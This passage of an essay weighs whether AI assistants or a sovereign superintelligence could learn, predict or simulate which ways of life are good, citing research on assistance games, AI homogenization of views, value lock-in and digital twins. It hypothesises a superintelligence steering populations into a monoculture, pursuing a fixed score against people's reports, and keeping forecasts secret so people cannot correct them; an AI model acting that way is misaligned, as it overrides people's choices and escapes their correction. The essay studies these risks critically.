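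A machine can do better if it accounts for the fact that the person is still learning. It gives the person each option regardless of what they ask for, but does this less and less often, and the rest of the time it supplies the option they have requested most. If the person most often asks for the option that has gone best for them, the share of mistakes shrinks towards zero. In a version where the machine moves first, Chan and colleagues found that trained machines chose varied options for the person, then let the person choose and observed the choices, and finally supplied what seemed to be the favourite.

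They also ran simulations with four options, 50 rounds and several simple learning strategies in place of real people. One simulated person usually chose the option with the best results so far and occasionally chose at random. A machine that correctly modeled this strategy raised the person's total reward by about 2.1 points. A machine that assumed the person already knew their preferences lowered it by almost 4. For all but one of the learning strategies, help based on that assumption was worse than no help.

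The person who learned best alone was not always the easiest for the machine to help. Staying with an option after a success and switching after a failure is a poor strategy alone, because it keeps leaving good options after one bad result. But the machine can infer from each request exactly how the last round went. With help, the strategy's total shortfall from the ideal was 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. This suggests that in experiments in living, people who complain and leave promptly may be more informative than people who loyally put up with problems.

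The model is a limited guide to ways of life. Rearranging someone's desk against their wishes, to see whether they like it, is a minor imposition, but making them spend ten years in a commune is not. Offering them the chance to join, or an easy way to visit, would respect them more, though the machine would learn only about those who accept. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good result when they experience it and that what they enjoy doesn't change, and Mill's life before 1826 gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

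Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) modeled people who are too afraid of losses and let the machine observe the rewards. They found that a machine with information about the bias can correct for it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that chooses what information to give a person who is learning from repeated decisions, and shows that the trade-offs depend partly on time preferences and on how well the person can learn.

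Assistance has also become more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. People rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the person in that game has a goal from the start, so the assistant only has to discover it. The assistant's success also depended on a model that could predict how people would respond to it.

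The hardest case is still the one closest to Mill's, because a way of life can change what a person cares about, as Wordsworth's poetry did for him. A machine that chooses someone's way of life therefore partly chooses the preferences by which that person will later judge the choice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence of changes to be fixed before the game begins. It shows that without such a restriction, there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) also points to work on assistants whose own actions interfere with what they can learn about the person.

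## Would a superintelligence with one model of flourishing end the variety?

An assistant that keeps offering the familiar option can trap one person in a mediocre life, but that person still has neighbours who live differently. Under a sovereign superintelligence, everyone might rely on the same assistant, which would also plan the schools and the railways. It could lead nearly everyone into one kind of life without forbidding any other, and people might report being happier at every step.

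### From a ranking to a monoculture

Imagine a mountain region where 100,000 people live by herding. A sovereign's model of flourishing rates their life at 6 out of 10 and life in a modern town at 7, so the average score rises whenever a herder moves to town. The system tells young herders, truthfully, that people like them usually say they are happier there. It offers them scholarships and good jobs, and it builds new clinics and railways where most people will use them. If 5 per cent of the remaining herders leave each year and nobody returns, the number left after t years is

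100,000 × 0.95ᵗ

or about 7,700 after fifty years and 590 after a hundred.

Everyone who left chose to leave, but each departure makes herding worse for those who stay, because the village school closes, the wool buyers stop coming, and young people can't find anyone to marry. When the rating for herding drops from 6 to 4, a system that takes ratings at face value will think the drop confirms its ranking. But the 4 is a rating of life in an emptying valley. Nobody can now observe what herding is like in a thriving valley, let alone in one with its own clinic and railway.

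Meanwhile, average satisfaction has risen from 6 to nearly 7, and the people in town may be sincere in their answers. The ranking could still be wrong. Perhaps one person in five would have been happier herding, or perhaps all the herders would have reached 8 if the system had spent the same money in the valley. After a century, some people will still have led both lives, but nearly all of them will have known herding only in its decline, as the valley emptied. Hardly anyone will be left who can compare the town with a thriving valley, as Mill's test requires.

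If the same thing happens to fishing villages, convents and communes, the result is a monoculture, a world in which nearly everyone lives the same kind of life. It might not look like a monoculture, because the system has no reason to interfere with choices that its model rates as equally good. People could differ widely in their music, clothes and hobbies while living alike in every respect that the model ranks.

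Relying on people's approval would not necessarily slow this down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Still, a system that learned only from approval would have little reason to hand such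 decisions back.

People also follow advice that does them no measurable good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with the model GPT-4o. Of these, 75 per cent reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. So if most herders take the system's advice, that is weak evidence that the advice was good.

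### Why a sovereign might keep the herders

A superintelligence would know that a life with a lower expected score can still be worth trying, as the arithmetic of lives A and B showed. If it were unsure of its model, it would have a reason to keep some people herding and to build a clinic in the valley so that the comparison was fair. Keeping some herders would also protect against the chance that the life its model favours is bad in some way that takes a century to appear.

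Much depends on whether the system treats its model of flourishing as its best estimate of what is good for people or simply as its goal. Evidence against the model is valuable to a system that treats it as an estimate. But if the model is the goal, a herder who says that town life lacks something important gives the system information about herders but no reason to change its goal. Greater intelligence would not help, because the system has made no mistake by its own standard. Designers who hope for an optimizer that keeps revising its estimate could end up with one that pursues a fixed score, and the two might behave identically for years.

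People can also converge on a way of life because they have learned that it is better. Nearly everyone who can get clean water drinks it, and no society needs some of its members to keep drinking from polluted rivers for comparison. If town life really is better for everyone, the world no longer needs the evidence it loses when herding disappears.

The difficulty is that people living in a monoculture can't easily tell whether knowledge or steering produced it. How the convergence happened is a better guide than how complete it is. People came to prefer clean water in many places, under different governments and religions, and many of them had seen what the dirty water did. By contrast, a million families who follow one adviser have mostly repeated its judgment. Statisticians have a formula for this. If N people each make a judgment of equal quality, and any two people's errors have a correlation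 of ρ, then averaging their judgments is as informative as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a million people and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about ten. The popularity of town life would therefore tell us much less under a shared adviser than it would if families had judged separately and could have gone back to a working valley.

### Copies of the best life

Even if the sovereign knew exactly which life was best, some people would still think a monoculture a poor use of the world. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, tries to explain why in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics that grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Population ethics compares worlds containing different people or different numbers of people.

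MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, people lead very different lives, all of them excellent, though some are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Two principles that are part of most theories imply that Homogeneity is better. Under the Pareto principle, a world improves if someone becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of the best-off person but stayed as different as before, Pareto implies that the new world would be better than Variety. Anonymity implies that it would be exactly as good as Homogeneity, because everyone in both worlds would have the same welfare, so Homogeneity must also be better than Variety.

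So far this has mattered little, since attempts to make people uniform have usually made them worse off. Digital minds could change that. A future civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources, and then run as many copies as its resources allowed.

MacAskill thinks variety is better. He points out that few people would spend an immensely long life repeating their single best moment, even if they could never get bored. He also compares lives to works of art, saying that the first *David* was worth more than any replica.

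His theory therefore gives diminishing value to experiences that resemble ones already plentiful in the world. It places every possible type of experience on a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience i of type tᵢ and welfare uᵢ adds intensity at its own spot and, more weakly, at spots nearby. For good experiences, the total intensity at a spot s is

I(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × σ(tᵢ, s)

where f turns welfare into intensity and σ shrinks with distance, reaching zero for types that are too dissimilar. A function φ then turns intensity into "illumination". It rises quickly at first, flattens out, and never exceeds 1. The good in the world is

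V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) dμ(s)

where C(s) is the most value that a spot can hold and μ measures how much of the landscape each region takes up. In the default version, MacAskill subtracts a matching term for bad experiences.

The effect appears in a simple case with two regions that do not affect each other, each worth at most 1, where x units of intensity in a region are worth φ(x) = x / (x + 1). Six units in one region are worth 6/7, or about 0.86. Split evenly, they are worth 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Even if the second region is so inefficient that it produces only one unit from the same resources, the total is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, which is still more than the 0.86 from concentrating everything in the best region. In MacAskill's own illustration, which uses nine regions with some spillover, a monoculture can never reach a value of 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach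 9.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts this but replies that the same is true of any theory on which art or nature has value apart from its benefits to people. He also describes how a monoculture could arise without a planner. If many beings each seek their own best life, they may all find the same one, even though they might all have preferred a world in which different groups agreed to live differently.

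On Earth, the theory would protect variety less than it seems to. In the version MacAskill favours, value adds up almost normally until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, and he says in the follow-up that a second identical life is worth almost as much as the first. Eight billion people are very few on that scale. A sovereign that followed this version might therefore see almost nothing wrong with moving the last herders into town.

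### A varied world that has stopped learning

MacAskill values variety for its own sake. He thinks its usefulness for exploring and learning explains only part of its appeal. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, replied in *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) that he has misunderstood why variety matters. Drawing on Humboldt and Mill, the institute argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living differently and arguing about the results, and that much of what they learn exists only in practice. On this view, a theorist who maps all valuable experiences has to assume knowledge that people will gain only later. MacAskill does not claim to have discovered such a map. He suggests treating its parts as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a theory of what is good.

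The reply combines Mill's argument from knowledge with the far more controversial claim that value itself comes into being as people live differently and argue about it. The objection does not need that second claim. MacAskill could also answer that a theory of what makes a world good is compatible with experiments, just as physicists hold theories while testing them. That is a fair defence of a philosopher whose readers are free to disagree, but a much weaker one of a sovereign that acts on the theory.

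Such a sovereign would try to produce experiences in every region of the landscape. The world would be full of different experiences, but the system could still have stopped learning what is good. The formula takes as given which experiences are similar, how big each region is and how much value it can hold, and it has no way to revise these settings in response to people's reports. If the map leaves out the fellowship of people who share a faith, a convent and a quiet boarding house might fall on the same spot, and the system would have no reason to keep both. If the boarding house were cheaper to run, the system could close the convent and record no loss of variety.

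A world could contain the full range of experiences without containing different ways of life, because MacAskill leans towards counting experiences rather than whole lives. His formula depends only on how much of each experience the world contains. It would give the same score to a world in which some people spend their lives herding and others spend theirs writing poetry, and a world in which everyone follows a single timetable with a little of both, provided the experiences added up to the same totals. Nobody on the shared timetable could find out what it is like to devote a whole life to either. Counting whole lives would solve this, but MacAskill worries that the theory would then favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

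A system designed to learn would look for lives that might be better than their scores suggest, including some that look unpromising, and would revise the scores based on the results. Its selection would differ from that of a system that maximizes variety, which keeps a life because it is unlike the others, even if everyone already knows how it turns out.

### What current AI does to variety

Researchers have started to measure whether today's language models make people more alike. Their studies measure texts, computer code and questionnaire answers rather than ways of life, and none involves a system with power over anyone's schooling, work or housing. At best, they test single steps in the process that could lead to monoculture, using systems that are much weaker than a superintelligence and that people can switch off.

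One step towards less variety would be everybody getting the same advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that reflect meaning and scored pairs for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

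Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. They compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more, since neither group has a proper sample of them, and comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors there is. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its answers more varied by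 these measures, so a system could apparently give more varied advice without retraining.

Similar advice could still push people in one direction. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, such as whether to leave a small town for a city. The models had to pick one of two options, and GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. The labels simplify the dilemmas, since people rarely move to a city for one reason, and newer models may choose differently. But if everyone consulted an adviser with this lean, small communities would lose people.

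There is some evidence that users pick up a model's leaning in values, though not for long. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or promote any values. Those who had talked to a model nevertheless put more weight on personal goals relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which they did without AI, the difference had almost vanished. The researchers detected no convergence in people's values or in their advice. But the conversations were short, so the study can't rule out that a lifetime with one adviser would have a lasting effect.

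The most informative result for ways of life may come from computer code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many such programs need an arbitrary number, called a seed, to start a random process. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, but its share grew about three times as fast after ChatGPT's release, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a seed. The wording of the code also became more alike, but the overall approaches to the problems did not. Burtch's explanation is that contestants chose the approach themselves and left the details to the AI. He did not observe who made which choice, and the approaches could also have stayed varied because the contests reward people for being different. If he is right, though,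 variety in ways of life would depend on whether people kept deciding for themselves where to live, what to work at and what to believe, and they would have more reason to delegate those decisions too as AI's judgment improved.

Some reports of homogenization are probably mistaken. Liu had earlier found that conservatives on a Reddit forum started to write more alike after late 2022, while liberals changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined this finding in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. When they replaced each comment in a large sample with a random one of the same length, 81 per cent of the difference between the groups remained, so the measure had mostly been picking up comment length. With better measures, they found that the two political camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, but had stopped before ChatGPT appeared.

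### Lock-in, with or without a superintelligence

A monoculture might last only a generation if people can still change their minds and try something else. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and is very hard to revise. It doesn't require a monoculture, since a sovereign that followed MacAskill's map forever would lock in one set of values in a world full of different experiences. But a monoculture makes lock-in more likely because it removes the examples that might prompt people to revise their values.

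Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how people and an AI could lock in a false belief together. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations, the AI pools everyone's beliefs, and each person then treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer whenever

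(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. New observations add to people's confidence at a steady rate, while the recycled opinions add to it exponentially, so chance errors from the early rounds soon outweigh anything people observe later. The theorem doesn't show how wrong the answer will be, and it assumes that nobody notices the double counting. A superintelligence surely would notice, but that would prevent the problem only if it also corrected for the double counting and people understood where its opinions came from.

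The evidence that language models are already narrowing the variety of people's ideas is mixed. Qiu and colleagues first simulated 100 people with a small language model, and on all four topics they tried, the simulated people converged on a view near one extreme. They then analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study, which is consistent with the models reducing variety. However, other events at those dates could have caused the turns, and they call the evidence preliminary.

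In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should willingly let superintelligent AI make decisions for them, according to Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

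The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a superintelligence is the most likely cause of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on his blog Overcoming Bias, he separates two routes to lock-in that he thinks MacAskill confuses. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition among many groups could slowly spread whichever values compete best. Hanson thinks a takeover would require one AI to pull ahead of everyone else implausibly fast. He also doubts that an AI's values would stay fixed just because it can live forever, since firms, nations and software can also last indefinitely but all change.

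MacAskill wants institutions that keep many values alive while people work out which are best, an idea related to his later proposal of viatopia, a state of society that keeps very good futures within reach. He admits this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to limit competition between cultures could lock in everyone's values much sooner than competition would. This objection is stronger against a sovereign superintelligence, even one whose designers told it to protect variety.

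In later essays on cultural drift, Hanson argues that cultural variety is already shrinking. He says that over the past few centuries, thousands of peasant cultures have merged into national ones, which are now merging into a single global culture led by its elites. Such a culture has few rivals left whose success could expose its mistakes. If he is right, a superintelligence might only complete what trade, schools and mass media began, and the world would still be losing evidence about how to live without one.

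Even as the world loses distinct cultures, as Hanson describes, individuals may be gaining more ways of life to choose from. A villager in 1700 lived in a world with far more distinct cultures but could see very few of them and join almost none. Someone in a large city today can choose among dozens of religions and hundreds of occupations, and can ask people who have tried them. For Mill's purposes, that is a gain. But the city's inhabitants mostly share the same schooling, medicine and kind of economy, so if one of those were making their lives worse, they could not discover it by comparing themselves with their neighbours.

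## Could a superintelligence predict or simulate the results instead?

A superintelligence that knew enough about minds and bodies might be able to tell people what they can't learn by comparing themselves with their neighbours. It could forecast how a particular person would fare in a commune or a herding village, so nobody would have to spend three years there to find out. Mill said that diversity would be useful until mankind could see all sides of a question, and a superintelligence might be able to do that before people can. Experiments in living would then be as unnecessary as eating berries to find out which are poisonous, now that chemists can test them.

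### Hayek's omniscient men

Friedrich Hayek accepted the logic of this challenge. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he wrote that if there were omniscient men, who knew our future wants as well as everything that affects our present ones, "there would be little case for liberty". In the same passage, reprinted in FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), he rests the case for freedom chiefly on everybody's ignorance. Econlib (2017) objects that he overstated the point, since a strong case for freedom would remain even if people knew exactly how they would use it. That seems right, but the remaining case would rest on people's claim to run their own lives rather than on their ignorance.

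Hayek thought real societies were nowhere near omniscience, because knowledge is scattered among millions of people. He wrote that the wisest person knows hardly more than the most ignorant, compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. Much of that knowledge consists of habits and skills that people have never put into words. He concluded that a society should let people try even things that almost nobody wants to do. A freedom that one person in a million uses may matter more than one that everybody uses, because that person may have a chance to learn something that nobody else could.

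This argument is strong against a planning ministry, whose officials can read only so many reports, but weaker against a machine that talks with billions of people every day. It could watch ten thousand commune meetings and learn the signs that somebody is about to walk out, even if nobody at the meetings could describe those signs.

But Hayek was also concerned with knowledge that nobody has yet. In a free society, he wrote, people's goals are "open", because a few people can take up a new end that later becomes the end of most. A machine could collect everything people know today and still lack what they would learn from a life nobody has led. Hayek imagined a society that permitted only what looked sensible given its best knowledge. Its members might learn to predict the results of everything they did and avoid all disappointment, but their predictions would cover only what they were willing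 to do. They might then stop advancing, because nothing would happen that could teach them anything.

Hayek is less helpful on judging the results of a trial. He expected the decline of groups with "wrong" beliefs to decide what is good, and this test has the same weakness as judging communes by how long they last.

### What people would want if they knew more

A machine could try to work out what people would learn if they kept experimenting, and then act on that. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something close to this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

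Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for humankind. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". He compares this to giving someone new knowledge, a year to think, or fifty years to mature, and seeing what they then believe. The AI would act where many people's results agreed.

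The clause about growing up together matters most for experiments in living. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include what people learn from one another, and presumably from one another's ways of life. If the extrapolation were accurate, people could have the lessons of a thousand communes without anyone having to live in one.

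Yudkowsky also allowed for cases where the extrapolation fails. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for self-contradiction. In his proposal, the AI should leave people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made, and it should stop if it finds too much spread and muddle. An AI built this way would not automatically empty the herders' valley, because if it could not tell what people would eventually think of herding, it would have a reason to keep herding possible. But this protects the herders only if the AI recognizes its uncertainty, since an AI that was confident in a wrong prediction would see no reason to keep that option open.

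Yudkowsky thought people should work out their own philosophies rather than consult the extrapolation as an oracle. Otherwise, the AI might one day extrapolate their thinking and find only the habit of asking the AI. Similarly, if people relied on an AI to forecast what they would learn by living differently, they could forget how to live differently, and the forecast has to start from people who still know how.

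### One adviser for many lives

The proposal resembles ideal-advisor theories in philosophy, which hold that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want for them. In Peter Railton's version, the advisor is vividly informed, makes no errors in reasoning, and considers what the person should want in their actual situation. These theories are meant to save desire theories from the problem of adaptive preferences, which are desires shaped by limited options. A girl who has never thought of going to secondary school may not want to go, but her informed self knows what school would have been like.

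An adviser helping a nurse choose between staying in her job, joining a commune and entering a religious order has to know what all three lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. The adviser needs something like first-hand experience, because descriptions are not enough. But some lives depend partly on not having had other experiences, such as the life of an Amish person who does not know what the rest of society offers. An adviser who remembers life in a city can no longer have that experience, and if she goes through the lives one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next. Erasing her memory before each life would solve this, but at the end she would have to regain all the memories at once and make sense of them, and nobody knows how a mind would do that. She might also see the nurse's limited life the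 way people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the nurse would be better off dead.

The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What people find in a life depends on their temperament, so an adviser who fully appreciated every life would need to be both shy and sociable, and both devout and sceptical. No person is like that, and if something were, the nurse could reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers.

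One reply is to give up the single viewpoint and have a machine model many versions of the nurse, each following one path, who then vote or bargain. No version would have to remember incompatible lives. But somebody has to decide which versions get a vote. If the machine models a hundred nurses who moved to different cities and one who took up herding, city life will probably win. The machine could learn from the votes what each version thinks, but not how much weight to give each one. A real society faces much the same difficulty when people who have led different lives argue about which is best.

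Another reply is that a superintelligence does not have to be an idealised version of anyone. A vet can know which food will make a dog ill without tasting it, and a machine could know that Alf would thrive in the commune and Betty would not without experiencing either life. Sobel and Rosati object to defining a person's good by what one idealised mind would want. Their objections to that definition are strong, but they don't limit how well a machine could predict what people will do and say.

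### The nurse and the vampire

Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, argues that people can't evaluate some experiences from outside when choosing whether to have them. According to Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, Sobel and Rosati raised the issue before Paul did. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul asks the reader to imagine an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. Such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. Paul's main real example is having a first child. She says other parents can report what it was like for them, but not what it will be like for you.

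The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. Harman points out that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Arpaly also blames poor imagination, and observes that most people have never considered that a giraffe's coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that partial knowledge is often enough to judge how likely we are to find a new experience desirable. If these replies work for people, they work better for a superintelligence, which could draw on millions of cases and overlook fewer such details. They are weakest for experiences like gaining sight, where a person may have nothing similar to build on.

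A machine could also use statistics instead of imagining the experience, but Moss describes a problem with this. Suppose that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't assume that her own chance is one half. More data would help a machine find the right group for each person, but with a way of life that nobody has tried, it may fail to identify which differences between people matter. Perhaps the commune suits people who grew up with many siblings, but earlier records gave no one a reason to check for this.

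So Paul's point about knowing what an experience is like gives little reason to doubt that an outside observer can predict how people will react. Her point about changed preferences is harder to answer. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that the nurse will be glad she joined the religious order if she joins, and glad she stayed out if she stays out. Even a complete prediction of her reactions wouldn't show which life is better for her, because she would judge by different standards in each.

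Trying the lives would not settle this either. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that even a randomised experiment is hard to interpret when the treatment radically changes the people who receive it, because they no longer match the comparison group and the mismatch does not show up in the data. If a commune drew lots for its places and the winners were happier two years later, life there might have given them more of what they always wanted, or it might have turned them into people who want what the commune offers. Changed preferences therefore make such lives hard to compare, but they give real experiments no clear advantage over a good forecast.

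### Predicting what people will discover

The philosopher Karl Popper objected more generally to forecasting human affairs. In a passage that the Cosmos Institute quotes against MacAskill, he writes that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". His book *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that because nobody can predict that growth scientifically, nobody can predict history. The claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable is plausible because predicting a discovery in full detail amounts to making it. Anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in 1900, equations included, would have discovered it five years before Einstein.

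The Cosmos Institute uses Popper's proof against anyone who ranks possible futures. The argument works well against a human theorist but not against every possible machine, because the proof is about whether a predictor, human or mechanical, can foresee its own future results. A mathematics teacher can predict fairaccurately what her pupils will know by June because she already knows it. Similarly, a superintelligence that worked out today what people would learn from a century of experiments would have that knowledge a century early.

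Still, Popper's argument limits what a superintelligence can know about itself. It can't foresee what it has yet to learn, so it can't be sure that later discoveries won't overturn its present model of flourishing. A sovereign's advice and railways also shape the lives it is forecasting, so to predict life in the valley fifty years from now, it has to predict its own decisions, which will depend on what it learns in the meantime. It could avoid this by fixing its plans now, but then it would have to ignore whatever it learned later.

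People may also respond to the forecast itself. A herder who hears that she will move to town by thirty might stay in the valley out of stubbornness, or stop looking for a way to make herding work. A skilled forecaster can allow for many such reactions. Keeping the forecast secret would avoid them all, but then the people it describes couldn't correct it.

### A commune inside a computer

A superintelligence could simulate a commune in detail, with members who cook, quarrel and leave, instead of forecasting from records. It could run the simulation a thousand times with different rules, which no real society could do.

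A crude simulation might leave out what matters most, such as the capacity for religious fellowship. Running it more times would not correct the error, because the model itself would be misspecified.

The superintelligence could fix this by making the simulated members respond as real people would, even to things nobody thought to list, but the simulation might then contain people who actually live the life. Many philosophers think that the right organisation of information is enough for a mind, whatever it runs on, while others think a mind needs a living body. If the first view is correct, the superintelligence would be carrying out the experiment in living inside a computer. Life B, described earlier, fails four times out of five. At those odds, testing a thousand such ways of life on a thousand simulated people each would give about 800,000 of them a bad life.

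Yudkowsky considered this problem in 2004. He pointed out that people imagine one another all the time without creating anyone, and he hoped that an AI could predict humanity's broad agreement without simulating each person in full. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that 78 to 82 per cent of people would accept some proposition. But he worried that forbidding conscious simulations might bias the results, particularly on moral questions such as which simulations count as conscious, and he asked readers to raise the problem with him again in a year.

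A simulation can fall somewhere between crude and faithful. A weather model predicts rain without producing any, and a machine could predict that a widow will credit her commune with saving her without any grief occurring in the simulation. It could do this because other widows have joined communes and talked about it. For a way of life that no one has tried, it would have fewer similar cases to learn from and would probably need to model more of what happens inside each person. So the risk of creating someone in the simulation may be greatest for the most unfamiliar ways of life, for which real evidence is also scarcest.

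A simulated commune would give the rest of humanity less than a real one does, even if its members were conscious and willing. The nurse could not visit for a week or work alongside the members. Unless the superintelligence let her talk to them, she would have only its account of their conclusions.

### How well AI models imitate real people

Existing simulations of people are much simpler. Researchers give a language model some information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would, which is often called building a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such twin as lossy by design, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

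*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test so far. Its latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five psychology experiments. Given only a person's age, race and similar facts, the model matched 60.4 per cent of their answers to a large social survey, barely better than always picking the most common answer. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent. When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

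Two hours of conversation were therefore enough to predict much of what people would say, but not what they would do with money. In games that involved trusting others or sharing with them, the detailed simulations predicted choices no better than the group average did, and their choices were closer to the one that earns the most than real people's were. The model also exaggerated the effects in the psychology experiments, typically almost fivefold, though it predicted well which effects would be larger.

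These experiments put people in situations that may have been new to them, but only for a few minutes. The survey questions were new to the model, but it was predicting views that people had mostly formed already. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Predicting the nurse's views on taxes from a long interview about her life differs from predicting what she would think of her life after ten years in a commune.

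*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could use answers that members of a Dutch panel gave before 2023 to predict what the same people said later. On the panel's regular questions, personal information raised the share of correct answers from about 48 per cent to about 54 per cent at best. The models did better on politics and family than on matters that depend more on lived experience, such as leisure and social life. They were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, which is a serious weakness for predicting experiments in living, because people who try unusual ways of life are probably unusual in other respects.

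*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to simulating a changing life. It followed 100 members of a British panel through 15 rounds of a survey and gave three small language models a running record of events in each person's life. With this record, the simulated people changed their answers between rounds in a more realistic pattern. On a measure where zero is a perfect match to the real group's pattern, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 for one model and from 0.36 to 0.34 for another. But the models received information about each event after it had happened, so the study does not show that they could predict its effects.

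Models can also estimate how satisfied people are with their lives. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gave four older models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their health and how free they felt. The models predicted life satisfaction more accurately in some countries than in others, so accurate predictions in one existing country don't guarantee accurate predictions elsewhere.

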